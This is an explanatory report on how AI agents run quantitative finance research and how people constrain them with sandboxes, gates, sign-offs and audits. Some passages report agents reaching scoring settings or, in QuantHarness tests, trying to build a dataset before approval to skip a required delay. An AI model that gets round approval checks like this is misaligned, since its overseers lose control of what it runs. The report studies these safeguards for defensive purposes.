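# AI Agents in Quantitative Finance Research: Human Oversight of Backtests and Documentation

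## How an agent carries out quantitative research, and where people can intervene

Quantitative investment research is the search for rules, computed from data, that predict which assets will do better than others. A researcher starts with a conjecture about markets, turns it into a formula, tests the formula on past prices and, if the results are good enough, asks someone with authority over money to back it. Language-model agents can now do nearly all of this. An *agent* is a language model that plans a task, calls tools such as databases and code interpreters, and acts on what they return. In their survey *Agentic Quantitative Trading*, Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add that such a system keeps track of its task and changes its behaviour in response to feedback. Academics run agents of this kind, and so do investment firms, including Man Group with its AlphaGPT.

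### One signal, from idea to approval

Momentum, one of the oldest ideas in the field, is that stocks that rose most over the past year tend to keep beating the stocks that fell. Research on an idea like this begins with stating it in a form that data could contradict. *AQuA* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) requires this of its agent too. Each proposal has to name a mechanism, a predicted direction and the results that would refute it. For momentum, the mechanism might be that investors react slowly to good news, and the idea would be refuted if later returns did not differ between past winners and past losers.

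Next, the agent queries the data. The stock list for each past date should include companies that later failed, and no figure should reflect anything learned after that date. *Point-in-time data* is data stored as it was known on each past date. Without it, the test can suffer from *look-ahead bias*, the use of information that was not available on the simulated date.

Code then turns the prices into a *signal*, a rule or number, computed from data, that should predict returns. Here the signal is today's price divided by the price 252 trading days ago (about a year), minus one. *What survives honest evaluation?* (Gencay, 2026) presents a system built for agents in which the whole calculation is one readable line, `momentum(window=252)`.

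A *backtest* simulates how a strategy would have performed on historical data. The program ranks the stocks by their signal, buys those at the top and sells short those at the bottom (it borrows shares and sells them, which pays off if they fall). It subtracts trading costs and records each day's gain or loss. The usual summary of those gains is the *Sharpe ratio*, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of that return. For a portfolio that is long some stocks and short others, Huang and Fan (2026), in *Beyond Prompting*, compute the annual figure from daily returns:

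Sharpe ratio = √252 × (mean daily return ÷ standard deviation of daily returns)

Suppose momentum earned 0.04% a day on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8%. The daily ratio is 0.05, and multiplying it by the square root of 252, about 15.9, gives an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.79. No risk-free rate is subtracted because the short sales fund the purchases.

Gencay ran a half-year version of momentum on large US companies, choosing the 200 most heavily traded at each date. The years 2017–2021 were *in-sample*, the data a researcher may consult while choosing and adjusting a strategy. The years 2022–2025 were *out-of-sample* and played no part in the choice. Momentum's Sharpe ratio was −0.07 in the first period and 0.01 in the second, compared with 0.98 and 0.67 for holding SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index. Momentum earned nothing even though the stock list consisted mostly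 of companies that still exist, a flaw that Gencay discloses and that tends to make active strategies look better.

Robustness tests come next. They change an assumption that should not matter much and check whether the result holds. When Gencay narrowed the universe to the 100 most traded stocks, momentum's out-of-sample Sharpe ratio rose to 0.71, but at 300 stocks the effect collapsed again. A researcher who had tried only the 100-stock version would have seen a respectable result. The rule, data, costs, results and known weaknesses then go into a written report. Finally, a person or committee decides whether to commit money, and on these results they should not.

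### What changes when an agent does the work

The agent follows the same sequence but repeats it without a person stepping in between rounds. In Huang and Fan's system, the agent proposes a batch of formulas, fixed code computes and backtests them, and each formula is promoted, held or retired according to preset thresholds. The agent then receives the log of outcomes and writes the next batch.

This makes it easy to run many *trials*, each of which evaluates one candidate strategy on historical data. In *Report2Alpha-Bench*, Zhang, Yang and Meng (2026) gave four models seven research reports from stockbrokers and had them develop the ideas over seven rounds. The 28 runs lasted between 1.6 and 7.9 hours and produced 3,897 backtested candidates, about 139 per run, which is too many for a person to read properly in an afternoon. The best of many trials also owes some of its score to luck. In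 one of Gencay's experiments, the best of 102 trials had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 in-sample and 0.18 afterwards.

Much of the code also goes unread, and code that runs may still not do what was requested. *Reliable Before Profitable* (Mao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested five agent systems on 97 explicit strategy requests. A panel of other language models judged whether each program did what the request specified and whether the run left evidence of it. With the coding agent Aider, 92 of the 97 strategies ran to completion, but only 77 passed. Most of the 15 that ran but failed had a requirement that the program did not meet or that the panel could not verify. The best system, Mao and colleagues' own QuantHarness, passed 88.

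Adding a second model as reviewer is probably only a partial remedy. Guo and colleagues warn that a reviewing agent may miss a date-alignment error because the code looks plausible. The inflated score then enters the agent's memory as a success, and later proposals build on it.

The system that produces a result also writes the report on it. *FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *silent failure* for a wrong result delivered in a report that looks as convincing as a correct one. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ranks evidence about an agent as an auditor would, with the agent's own reasoning and stated confidence last, below internal logs, independent re-runs, inspection of the model and records from outside parties. Under its rule, nobody should sign off a stage on the agent's account alone. Software can do part of this checking. For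 example, the research environment in *Vibe-Trading* (2026) validates the written report against the evidence admitted during the run.

### What agents can do at present

*Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that gives a fair idea of current ability. It gave nine models raw market data on 3,042 Chinese stocks, down to individual orders and trades. Each model wrote code to score the stocks, could test at most five candidates on data from 2022–2023, and committed to one. The evaluator ran that strategy once, without changes, on 2024 data the model had never seen. It bought equal amounts of the 75 top-scored stocks and charged realistic trading costs. The 2024 result makes up 70% of the total score, which runs from 0 to 100, but the formula for that part is unpublished.

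Qian and colleagues ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort, 38 configurations in all. These are the highest-scoring ones:

| Model | Total score | Annualised return in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.3 | 10.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 51.1 | 8.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 47.6 | 8.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.3 | 4.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 43.0 | −2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 40.9 | −12.2% |
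| GLM-5.3 | 38.9 | −7.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 38.3 | −8.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 36.5 | −5.7% |
| *All stocks, equally weighted, before costs* | – | *17.1%* |

None of these nine beat the market. One lower-scoring configuration, GPT-6 Sol at medium effort, narrowly did, returning 18.4% after falling 35.9% from its peak. One such win among 38 attempts in a single year is weak evidence of skill.

The leading run shows how an agent uses feedback. Astra's first three candidates had no rule about when to invest. After results showed losses in both research years, its fourth and fifth candidates bought stocks only when recent returns across the market were positive. That rule kept it in cash on about 75% of trading days in 2024, so it avoided the crash at the start of the year but missed most of the rebound. Its lead therefore came mostly from staying out of the market rather than from better stock-picking.

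Feedback also led to some *overfitting*, which means fitting a strategy to accidents of the historical sample, so that its performance does not persist. Compared with writing a strategy in one attempt, iterating raised the average score by 10.4 points on the research years (2022–2023) but by only 5.7 on 2024, so some of what the models learned was specific to the earlier period.

Agents seem able to find real patterns but are much less reliable at turning them into a strategy worth funding. In 19 of the 28 runs in Report2Alpha-Bench, the signals that a fixed rule selected from the agent's candidates reached a Sharpe ratio of at least 2 on unseen data from 2024–2025. But Zhang and colleagues ignored trading costs and removed returns due to common styles such as company size, so they measured whether a pattern persists, which is easier to achieve than making money from it. In Quant-Arena, most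 models ranked stocks with some skill across the whole market, but for six of the nine, the top tenth of the ranking, from which the portfolio bought, earned less than the second or third tenth.

The public leaderboard also lists Kepler-1, a proprietary strategy that scored 77.6 and nearly doubled its money in 2024. Einsia AI developed both Kepler-1 and the benchmark, so the comparison needs outside confirmation.

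### Limits, gates, sign-offs and audit

As agents take over the testing, the researcher's job moves from writing formulas to what *Towards Autonomous Formulaic Alpha Discovery* (2026) calls "governing the search process". People can do that before, during or after a run.

Before the run, people decide which data and tools the agent can reach, how many trials it gets, and which code does the scoring. In AQuA, people write the data splits and the evaluator, and the agent can submit only expressions in a restricted language that has no command for changing either. An instruction in a prompt is a weaker limit because it doesn't block access. Zhang and colleagues relied on prompts and workflow to keep their agents away from the test-period data and the scoring settings. A search of the logs found no command that read the test data, but found one that read the scoring settings. This did no harm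 because the prompts already contained the same information.

During the run, work passes through gates and sign-offs. A *gate* is fixed code that checks the work against a condition set beforehand, and a *sign-off* is a decision by a person. *Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026), an independent researcher's account of an open-source research loop, describes both. A candidate strategy must meet several conditions, including staying profitable after costs, and again when those costs are raised. The program then stops before the *holdout*, a stretch of data kept unseen until a final test, and opens it only when a person explicitly tells it to.

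Gates catch the errors that somebody foresaw. In one of Zhang's campaigns, four of 232 simple trading rules passed the first set of gates. Some of the four bought after a 20-day fall and others after a 20-day rise. Since opposite conditions worked equally well, the conditions carried no information, and the rules had passed because they owned these funds while prices went up. Each rule looked fine on its own, so the fault showed only when someone read them side by side. That comparison is a good use of a person's time if the gates have cut hundreds of candidates to a handful.

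A sign-off also has to apply to one exact version of the work. In 14 test cases, Mao and colleagues replaced the strategy after it was approved but before it was finally stored. The system caught all 14 replacements when it used an identity check, but let them all through as approved when it didn't. The approver in that experiment was a model, but a person's approval could just as easily end up on the wrong version.

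Audit comes afterwards, when someone other than the author reconstructs the result from the *ledger*, the running record of every proposal, trial, rejection and result. Audit is the least developed of the three. Ren and colleagues found almost no research on auditing trading agents, and no study that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. Published work often omits much simpler facts. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) examined 80 systems and found reports of time-ordered data splits for 50, controls for failed companies missing from the data for 48, and trading costs for 47.

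The table below lists the *checkpoints* in workflow order. A checkpoint is any point where a person or a program can stop the work or send it back. *Pre-registration*, in the first row, means fixing the hypothesis, the test and the pass conditions in writing before anyone sees a result.

| Stage | Checkpoint | Who or what decides | Error it should catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Pre-registration | Person | An explanation or pass mark invented to suit the result |
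| Data query | Access limits and point-in-time data | Code, under rules a person wrote | Look-ahead bias; failed companies missing from the sample |
| Code | Trial run, then comparison with the written request | Code for the run, a reviewer for the comparison | A program that runs but applies a different rule |
| Backtest | Evaluator that the agent cannot edit, with costs included | Code | Profits that exist only because trading was free or the test was altered |
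| Repeated trials | Trial budget and a count of every attempt | Code | A lucky winner presented as a discovery |
| Robustness tests | Gates on higher costs, separate years and other sets of stocks | Code, with a person comparing the survivors | A result that depends on one assumption or one rising market |
| Final test | Holdout, opened once | A person opens it, code applies the pass mark | Overfitting |
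| Written report | Recalculation of each figure from stored results | Code, then a reader | Silent failure |
| Approval | Sign-off tied to one exact version | Person or committee | A strategy with no economic sense, or one that nobody reviewed |
| After approval | Audit from the ledger | Someone independent of the author | Whatever the earlier checkpoints missed |

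## Limiting what the agent can run and query

An agent that writes its own research code can do whatever its computer allows, which may include reading the test data or changing the scoring. Designers limit this in three main ways. They let the agent write any program but run it in a closed environment, give it a fixed set of tools that check each request, or accept only a description of the strategy and run it with code that people wrote.

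| | Free code in a sandbox | Validated tools | Proposals written as data |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent submits | A program | A series of tool calls that build a strategy | One structured document |
| Checks | Limits on files and network, then a scan, test run or review of the code | Each call, against a list of permitted features and values | The whole document, against a fixed format and vocabulary |
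| After a rejection | An error message and usually a limited number of repairs | An error message, and the agent corrects that call | No test; the agent has to propose again |
| What can still go wrong | The code runs but uses the wrong data or the wrong rule | A feature or the evaluator contains an error; no tool fits the idea | The trusted code contains an error; the vocabulary cannot express the idea |

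### Free code in a sandbox

A *sandbox* is an environment where a program can run without reaching the rest of the computer. The most common kind, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is a container that the system creates for one task and destroys afterwards. The operator can cut off the network, block writing to disk and stop the code from launching other programs. *The Little Scientist* (2026), a study of algorithm discovery outside finance, ran candidate programs in a strict sandbox with no access to files, the network or system calls. The programs could import only two numerical libraries and most of Python's standard library.

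Those terms covered the candidate programs but not the agents that wrote them, which still had optional web search. In a backtest, that would be a serious gap, because an agent that can look up which stocks did well in 2024 can write those stocks into a program that never accesses the network.

A sandbox also does not make the calculation correct, so free-code systems check the program as well. In *AlphaSchema* (2026), the agent receives a trading plan and writes code for a fast and a slow version. Before any backtest, software guards check that the code follows the data rules, is numerically stable and shows no sign of look-ahead. Code that fails gets one repair attempt, and if it fails again the plan scores zero. This keeps broken code out of the results, but a good idea that is hard to program can also score zero.

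Automatic scans raise false alarms and can miss real problems. In Report2Alpha-Bench, where agents wrote free-form code, Zhang and colleagues scanned all 3,897 candidates for places that read same-day data not yet known when the market opened. The scan flagged 627 candidates. In 417 of them, the code read only the previous day's values. The other 210 all came from one run and did read the day's closing price, to check whether a stock could be traded. The scan cannot follow data that the program reaches under a second name or through a calculated memory address, so unflagged code may still read data that was not yet known.

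Guo and colleagues based their warning about model reviewers on a failure in an early version of AQuA, in which one agent wrote signals as code and another reviewed them for look-ahead. One signal was meant to measure how busy trading had been so far that day by dividing the volume since the open by a daily figure. The code used the full day's volume, which isn't known until the close, but the reviewer approved it because the description sounded backward-looking. The signal predicted returns far better than similar ones until the researchers divided the evaluation period differently and the advantage vanished. A manual audit found the cause. The researchers then replaced free-form code with AQuA's restricted language, in which no combination of operators can produce a full-day total.

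AQuA's author and reviewer shared a blind spot, which is a reason to discount agreement among model reviewers. In *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026), a small model rewrites its signal code and the guidance for its own search, while the financial evaluator stays fixed. Four other models each audited the same 30 of its signals for leaks, and all 120 verdicts were clean. If those four models also share a blind spot, their four verdicts on a signal are little better evidence than one.

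### Validated tools

The agent in Gencay's system assembles a strategy with tools such as `add_feature`, `add_signal_term` and `finalize`, and never writes code. The tools draw on a registry of the features and portfolio types the system can compute. When the agent asks for 252-day momentum, the system checks that the feature exists, that 252 is a permitted value and that later steps refer only to things already added. An invalid call returns an error that describes the problem, and the agent corrects it before moving on. Time shifts can only go backwards. The registry contains a feature that uses tomorrow's return, planted for an experiment, but the agent can't select it with its tools.

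A separate audit then checks the finished plan. It rejects plans that break a rule, for example by using outside news before a publication delay has passed, and never repairs them. Fixed code runs the plans that pass.

To see what the checks contributed, Gencay ran a version in which the model wrote each strategy in JSON with no validation along the way. All 60 proposals failed because they named features or parameters that did not exist or were not allowed. With the tools, 99 of 100 proposals from gpt-4.1 and 80 of 100 from claude-sonnet-5 were valid. Of claude-sonnet-5's 20 failures, 16 gave two features the same role and four were empty. The system rejected all 20 before any backtest.

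The tools also list each feature's exact parameters, so the comparison changes two things at once. Some of the improvement may come from showing the agent its options, and a good catalogue alone might have fixed many of the 60. Validity also means only that the system can run the strategy, and none of these strategies survived Gencay's correction for the size of the search.

A tool can also be acceptable at one stage and harmful at another. QuantHarness, from Mao and colleagues, offers the agent only the tools for its current stage. With this limit, all 30 test workflows finished correctly, compared with 23 when the agent saw more tools, received no guidance and faced fewer checks. In a more direct test of the check, the agent could avoid an artificial delay by building its dataset before approval, and it tried to in 22 of 30 cases. QuantHarness blocked all 22 attempts, whereas all 22 created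 files when the check was removed.

### Proposals written as data

In *Hard to Fool*, Zhang accepts only a JSON document with two fields, `hypothesis` and `rationale`. The hypothesis gives a time of day to enter, a true-or-false condition on approved price observations, and one of two options trades whose maximum loss is known in advance. For example, a proposal might be "at 10:30, if the index is up since the open, buy a call spread of this width". Trusted code turns the proposal into a backtest.

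The validator rejects a document that has an extra field, an unknown term, an impossible time, too many nested conditions or a number out of range. The ledger keeps the rejected document, but the attempt doesn't use up a trial. The program also rejects near-copies of earlier ideas and admits at most two candidates from any one family, so the agent can't use all its trials adjusting a single parameter.

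Zhang's earlier design let the model return a Python program, so it needed a sandbox that removed login credentials, blocked imports and other capabilities, and used a digital fingerprint (a *hash*) to fix the evaluator's contents. Even so, a candidate could do things the evaluator had not been built to handle. With data-only proposals, there is no model-written code to contain, and the evaluator can price every proposal that gets through. The model also matters less to the integrity of the test. Zhang's reference setup uses a 7-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, and replacing it changes the ideas but not how the program scores them.

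Formulas can serve the same purpose. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Hypotheses to Factors*, had an agent search for signals in cryptocurrency markets by writing recipes over approved point-in-time columns. One example is:

score = rank[−0.6 × log(1 + market value) + 0.5 × (10-day average price range) − 0.2 × (3-day average change in volume)]

The recipe favours small tokens with wide daily price swings and no recent surge in trading. Each recipe must be simple enough for a person to inspect. The agent cannot change the configuration file that contains the data splits, pass marks and trading costs.

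Other systems generate code from a formula. *AlphaAgent* (2025) puts a library of standard operators between the idea and the program because code written directly by language models varied in quality. In *AlphaSeek* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), software parses the agent's formula into a tree, checks its structure and compiles it. The system also scores whether the hypothesis, its description and the formula agree, and has the agent try again if they don't.

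These limits depend on the trusted code being correct. In *AutoScientist-Quant*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed evaluation code they had reused from earlier agent projects and found two errors. The code calculated predictive accuracy over the whole sample instead of the test period, and it scored models on data they had been trained on. Locking an evaluator keeps the agent from tampering with it, but any mistake in the evaluator then affects every candidate, so that code deserves closer human review than any single strategy.

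### What a fixed vocabulary rules out

Under these limits, the agent cannot test an idea outside the vocabulary until somebody extends the trusted code. Zhang openly accepts this restriction. A format with two options trades and a few price observations cannot express an idea about company earnings, for example. Gencay left news sentiment and company accounts out of the main searches because the outside sources were hard to reproduce. The failure of those searches is therefore evidence about price and volume features, but much weaker evidence about what an agent could find with a wider range of data.

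Extending a vocabulary takes work but can allow it to express more complex strategies. Gencay also wanted to test a human trader's strategy that enters on one rule, holds, and exits on another. A formula that recalculates its positions each day without reference to earlier ones cannot express that, so the system includes a portfolio type that records its current holdings. The trader's rules became a network of 84 linked steps, and its entry and exit conditions matched a reference version of the original strategy at every point in the price history.

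Builders of free-code systems think the restriction is too severe. *FactorEngine* (Lin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes programs that run under execution constraints instead of a search over a fixed grammar of operators. Its agents also extract ideas from financial reports, verify them and turn them into code. Free code is useful for this because a report may describe a chain of conditions that no ready-made operator covers.

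Li and colleagues let their coding agents do a wide range of work, including debugging, training prediction models and choosing among them. On large Chinese stocks, the agents' signals beat the index by 1.8% a year after costs in a test period from June 2023 to May 2026, while two earlier agent systems lagged it by 1.6% and 2.3%. The freedom to write code doesn't seem to explain the better result, because the same system lagged the index by 2.4% without its search strategy, signal selection and model search.

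A fair test would run the same agent twice on the same data with the same number of trials, once with free code and once with a fixed vocabulary of operators. Neither Gencay nor Zhang ran one. Until someone does, a sensible compromise may be to let agents explore in free code, but to count a result as evidence only after the idea has been rewritten in approved operators and tested again. People would then add operators to the vocabulary where the agent's exploration had shown a reason to.

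### Data, orders and compute

Ordinary permissions matter under all three designs. The simplest is read-only access, which lets the agent query market data but not alter it. Mao and colleagues give each agent a read-only snapshot with a version number, so a later reader can tell which data a result came from. The evaluator keeps the test period, trading costs and marking criteria hidden from the agent.

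Licences restrict where data may go. Gencay's sources do not allow redistribution, so the public archive contains hashes of the data, and the system includes scripts that rebuild the dataset from the original suppliers. An investment firm has a related problem if an outside company hosts its model, because every row of data that the agent reads into its prompt goes to that company. The firm should check that its licence permits this, and it can reduce the amount of data sent by using query tools that return summaries or a limited number of rows.

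A research agent does not need to place orders, so it is safest to give it no brokerage credentials. Zhang's program also labels each exported finding `research_only` and `execution_authorized: false`, but these labels offer protection only if the trading system checks them.

Compute budgets stop a search from running indefinitely. In Li and colleagues' system, every new candidate signal reduces a shared budget, and the search must stop when the budget reaches zero. QuantHarness allows a fixed number of repair attempts, then ends the run without an accepted strategy. Zhang's program treats an exhausted budget as a pause, never as a success. Allowing a run to end without a result is important because an agent that has to deliver something will submit its best candidate even if all the candidates are bad.

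### Evidence from live agents

Some of the largest-scale evidence on how limits shape agents comes from trading rather than research. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) studied two groups of cryptocurrency agents that their own laboratory ran. The first group had 3,505 accounts, which traded real money for 21 days. The second had more than 500 agents over ten weeks, most of them trading simulated money at live prices. Users steered their agents with written instructions and sliders from 1 to 5.

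The software around the model had large effects. In the second group, each one-step increase on the risk slider was associated with a 0.425 increase in leverage, the size of a position relative to the money behind it. Agents also saw a list of the three coins that had risen most, and they bought the third-ranked coin 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was otherwise comparable but just missed the list.

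Written instructions worked less well. One prompt told agents to calculate how far the price could move before the exchange forcibly closed their position. Agents that did the calculation took positions of the same size as those that didn't, and had forced closures more often (5.8% against 1.2%). Barton and colleagues think agents did the calculation mostly when they were already trading aggressively, and conclude that such limits belong in the code that places the order. A slider may not be a hard limit either. In the first group the sliders overrode the written strategy, but in the second the written strategy often overrode the slider for trading frequency.

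Changing the model made little difference to results when Barton and colleagues replayed 416 recorded situations with three models. The average shortfall from the best achievable result was between 2.63% and 2.64% for all three. The models differed in consistency. Over three repeats of the same situation, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of cases and two Qwen models in 90–95%. In this replay, then, the claim that constraints matter more than the model holds for the quality of decisions but not for their consistency. The live data can't settle whether the claim is true, because 86 of the 91 active agents in the second group ran the same model on the day the researchers counted.

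*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) found in backtests that prompt rules and account rules changed how much stock the agents held but not which stocks they picked. A higher return under looser rules may therefore mean only that the agent had more money in a rising market. The paper recommends comparing each pick with randomly chosen stocks from the same sector on the same day.

Barton and colleagues' result on the display is probably the most relevant to research. An agent picks features from a catalogue much as those agents picked coins from a list, so the order of the catalogue may influence which ideas it tests. Shuffling the order between runs would be an easy way to check.

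## Keeping future information out of the backtest

Restricting the agent doesn't help if the backtest contains information from the future. That information can enter through the data, the list of stocks, the formula, the simulated trade, the documents the agent retrieves, and the model's training.

### Data from after the decision

Many figures change after their first release. Suppose a company reports earnings of $1.00 a share in May and corrects them to $0.80 in November. A database that keeps only the latest figure shows $0.80 for May, so a backtest can avoid the stock six months before the correction was public. Point-in-time data prevents this by storing both figures, each with the date it became public. A similar problem occurs when a database dates earnings to the end of the quarter instead of the day they were released. If the quarter ended in March, the backtest gets the earnings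 weeks early.

A backtest that trades on news needs each headline's publication time as well as its date. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* used headlines from 2026 to test a rule that buys a stock for one day after news that the company beat forecasts or raised its outlook, and sells it short after the opposite. When the backtest matched headlines to prices by calendar date and traded at that day's close, the rule earned 0.32% per trade, but it lost 0.067% per trade with publication times and trades at the next open. Most of the difference came from 178 headlines published after the market closed. These earned 1.03% per trade when matched by date, because the backtest traded on them before they were published.

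Trading at the next open gives some protection even when agents see news too early. In one experiment, agents saw the evening's headlines before they decided but still traded at the next open. Their returns did not improve measurably, since the opening price already reflected the news. As a precaution, the benchmark also makes any item with a date but no time available to agents only from the end of that day.

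*Survivorship bias* arises when the list of stocks leaves out companies that failed or shrank. The same benchmark uses 56 of today's large US companies. Holding all 56 in equal amounts would have returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for SPY, because companies that are large now are mostly ones that did well. The list also makes individual trades look better than they were. Over the next 20 trading days, the stocks that agents bought beat SPY by 1.01%, but the stocks they sold also beat it, by 0.94%, so the first figure is little evidence of skill. Comparing a strategy with an equal holding of every stock on its list removes much of this distortion.

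A list that includes every company that left the market can be expensive, because it requires commercial data. Gencay's list of 453 companies includes only eight that left during the sample period. The omission matters less here because it favoured the strategies that Gencay rejected. If one of them had passed, the omission would be a serious objection.

### Formulas and trades that use later prices

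A formula can use future information even when every price has the right date. Xia and colleagues give the example of a centred moving average, which averages prices from the days on both sides of a date, so Wednesday's value depends on Thursday's price. The volume signal that AQuA's reviewer approved also used future information, but from later the same day.

A backtest can also simulate a trade too early. For example, a rule might buy a stock after any day it closes above its opening price and sell it one day later. In this simplified example, trading is free and each day opens at the previous day's close.

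| Day | Open | Close | Signal | Return if bought at the same day's open | Return if bought at the next day's open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 100 | 102 | Buy | +2.0% | −1.0% |
| Tuesday | 102 | 101 | None | – | – |
| Wednesday | 101 | 103 | Buy | +2.0% | −1.0% |
| Thursday | 103 | 102 | None | – | – |
| *Total* | | | | *+4.0%* | *−1.9%* |

Both columns use the same rule and prices. The faulty backtest buys at Monday's open because Monday turned out to be a good day, so in this example it cannot lose. The correct one buys on Tuesday morning, when the signal is available, and loses 1.9% while the stock gains 2%.

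Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Alpha Disappears*, measured how much errors like this add to a backtest. They used daily prices and volumes for 439 large US companies and 186 Chinese ones, with a separate test for each year from 2016 to 2024. In the correct version, a model ranks the stocks after the close and buys the top tenth at the next open. The researchers then changed one convention at a time and kept everything else the same. These are the results for ridge regression, a simple linear model, when it predicts returns over five days and pays costs of 0.05%:

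| Change to the backtest | US: effect on Sharpe ratio | China: effect on Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| *None (Sharpe ratio of the correct version)* | *0.68* | *0.84* |
| Features include prices up to three days ahead | +19.43 | +21.70 |
| Signal uses the whole day's prices, trade happens at that day's open | +21.65 | +26.16 |
| Features scaled with averages from the whole sample | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Links between stocks estimated partly from later returns | −0.05 | −0.05 |
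| Signal uses the closing price, trade happens at that same close | −0.03 | −0.16 |

For this model, the two large effects appeared in all nine years in both markets. A tree-based model gained about as much, but some others gained much less. A neural network that processes prices in sequence gained between 4 and 5 on the US data. A fixed momentum rule doesn't use the centred features, so it gained nothing from them, but it gained 5.41 from buying at the same day's open.

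Small effects may be more dangerous in practice, because anyone would question a Sharpe ratio of 20. With the tree-based model on the Chinese data, trading at the same close raised the ratio from 0.93 to 1.41, which is believable for a good strategy. This increase may be noise, since the same change lowered the ratio for some other models.

Errors can also combine, and testing one change at a time doesn't measure this. Trading at the close added little when the signal used only prices and volumes up to that close, but in the headline example it let the backtest profit from news released later that evening.

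### Why statistical tests miss a leak

Gencay built a strategy by hand on the registry's planted feature, which uses the next day's return. The strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 in the design period (2017–2021) and 51.5 in the evaluation period (2022–2025). Its deflated Sharpe ratio, which corrects for the number of strategies tried, was 1.00, the maximum.

Correcting for the number of strategies tried accounts for the chance that the best one was lucky, but it does not address leaked future information. A strategy that is given the next day's return earns its simulated profits reliably. A holdout can expose a lucky strategy, which tends to fail on new data. It does not expose a leak, because the same faulty data or code supplies future returns there too, and a longer test makes the false result look more certain.

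Gencay deliberately chose an extreme case and advises reviewers to suspect the data whenever a Sharpe ratio reaches two digits. This rule helps catch gross errors, but a leak in one minor feature might raise a ratio from 0.5 to 1.2 and go unnoticed. Statistics can sometimes hint at a leak, as they did with AQuA's volume signal, but they don't show where it is.

### Documents with the wrong date

An agent that reads news may search the web with a filter meant to exclude pages from after the simulated date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested such filters on about 390 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. At least one page contained major information from after the cutoff for 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo. At least one page gave the answer outright for 41% of the questions on Google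 and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

Some pages had changed since publication. A 2017 database of missile tests, for example, listed launches up to 2023. Others were old articles with a sidebar of current headlines. Some had the wrong date, such as a page "last updated" in 2020 that mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. Even an omission can reveal the outcome, as when a timeline of US–Iran conflict that runs to 2025 mentions no war.

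Pages that leaked future information made a model look much better at forecasting. El Lahib and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. On 93 questions, the model scored 0.24 with clean pages, about the same as with no pages, and 0.11 with pages that contained major leaks. The questions were not about stock prices, and the same model rated the leaks and made the forecasts, so the exact rates may not carry over to finance.

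The order of search results can also leak information. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) searched for "Yamal" with results limited to early 2022. The top five results included a fan-forum discussion of Lamine Yamal, then an unknown 14-year-old footballer. Checking the text of each page would not catch this leak, because the page is from 2022 and only its high ranking reflects later information. El Lahib and colleagues recommend using stored snapshots of the web with reliable dates. The search engine that ranks the snapshots should not use later information either.

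### What the model remembers

A model may also know the test period from its training. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day stretches of 2022. The rank correlation between its answers and the real moves was 0.69, where 1 is a perfect ordering. For periods after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25 and not clearly different from zero.

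*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested how such memory affects returns by running five published trading agents on GPT-4o, whose training data ends in October 2023. The agents traded in two half-year periods when the market rose by about the same amount (13.8% in 2021 and 13.4% in 2024). Their Sharpe ratios were 51–62% lower in the later period, and their returns were 50–72% lower.

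Two further experiments tested memory more directly. In the first, three models averaged between 85% and 93% on the four types of question in a set of 2,000 about past prices and market events. In the second, the researchers altered the agents' inputs, for example by removing an earnings report or replacing the price history with a random one, and between 69% and 82% of the predictions stayed the same. Memory would explain this, but the agents might also have made little use of their inputs for some other reason.

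Benhenda (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Bench*, added models that are meant to have no memory of either period. The Pitinf models, a commercial family, have an effective cutoff of January 2020. Each model traded five large technology stocks for half a year in 2021 and half a year in 2024. The table shows returns above or below simply holding the five stocks, in percentage points:

| Model or rule | 2021 | 2024 | Change |
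|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Pitinf-Small | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Pitinf-Medium | +2.4 | +3.3 | +0.9 |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Momentum rule | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |
| Random trading | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |

Memory would explain the contrast between ordinary and dated models. But the result of random trading, which uses no memory, also fell by 10.3 points, while a moving-average rule's result improved by 9.9. The test covered five stocks and two half-years, so part of the 15–22 point drop could be chance.

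Other evidence suggests that the information a model has memorized doesn't always affect its forecasts. GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts for 2022 were no better when the prompt included company names than when it hid them. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) predicted returns from financial news with models trained up to different dates and found only a modest look-ahead effect. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) did find a statistically significant one. Models whose training covered the outcome gained an extra 0.264% per standard deviation. The effect probably depends on the task, and it is safest to assume it exists until someone has tested for it.

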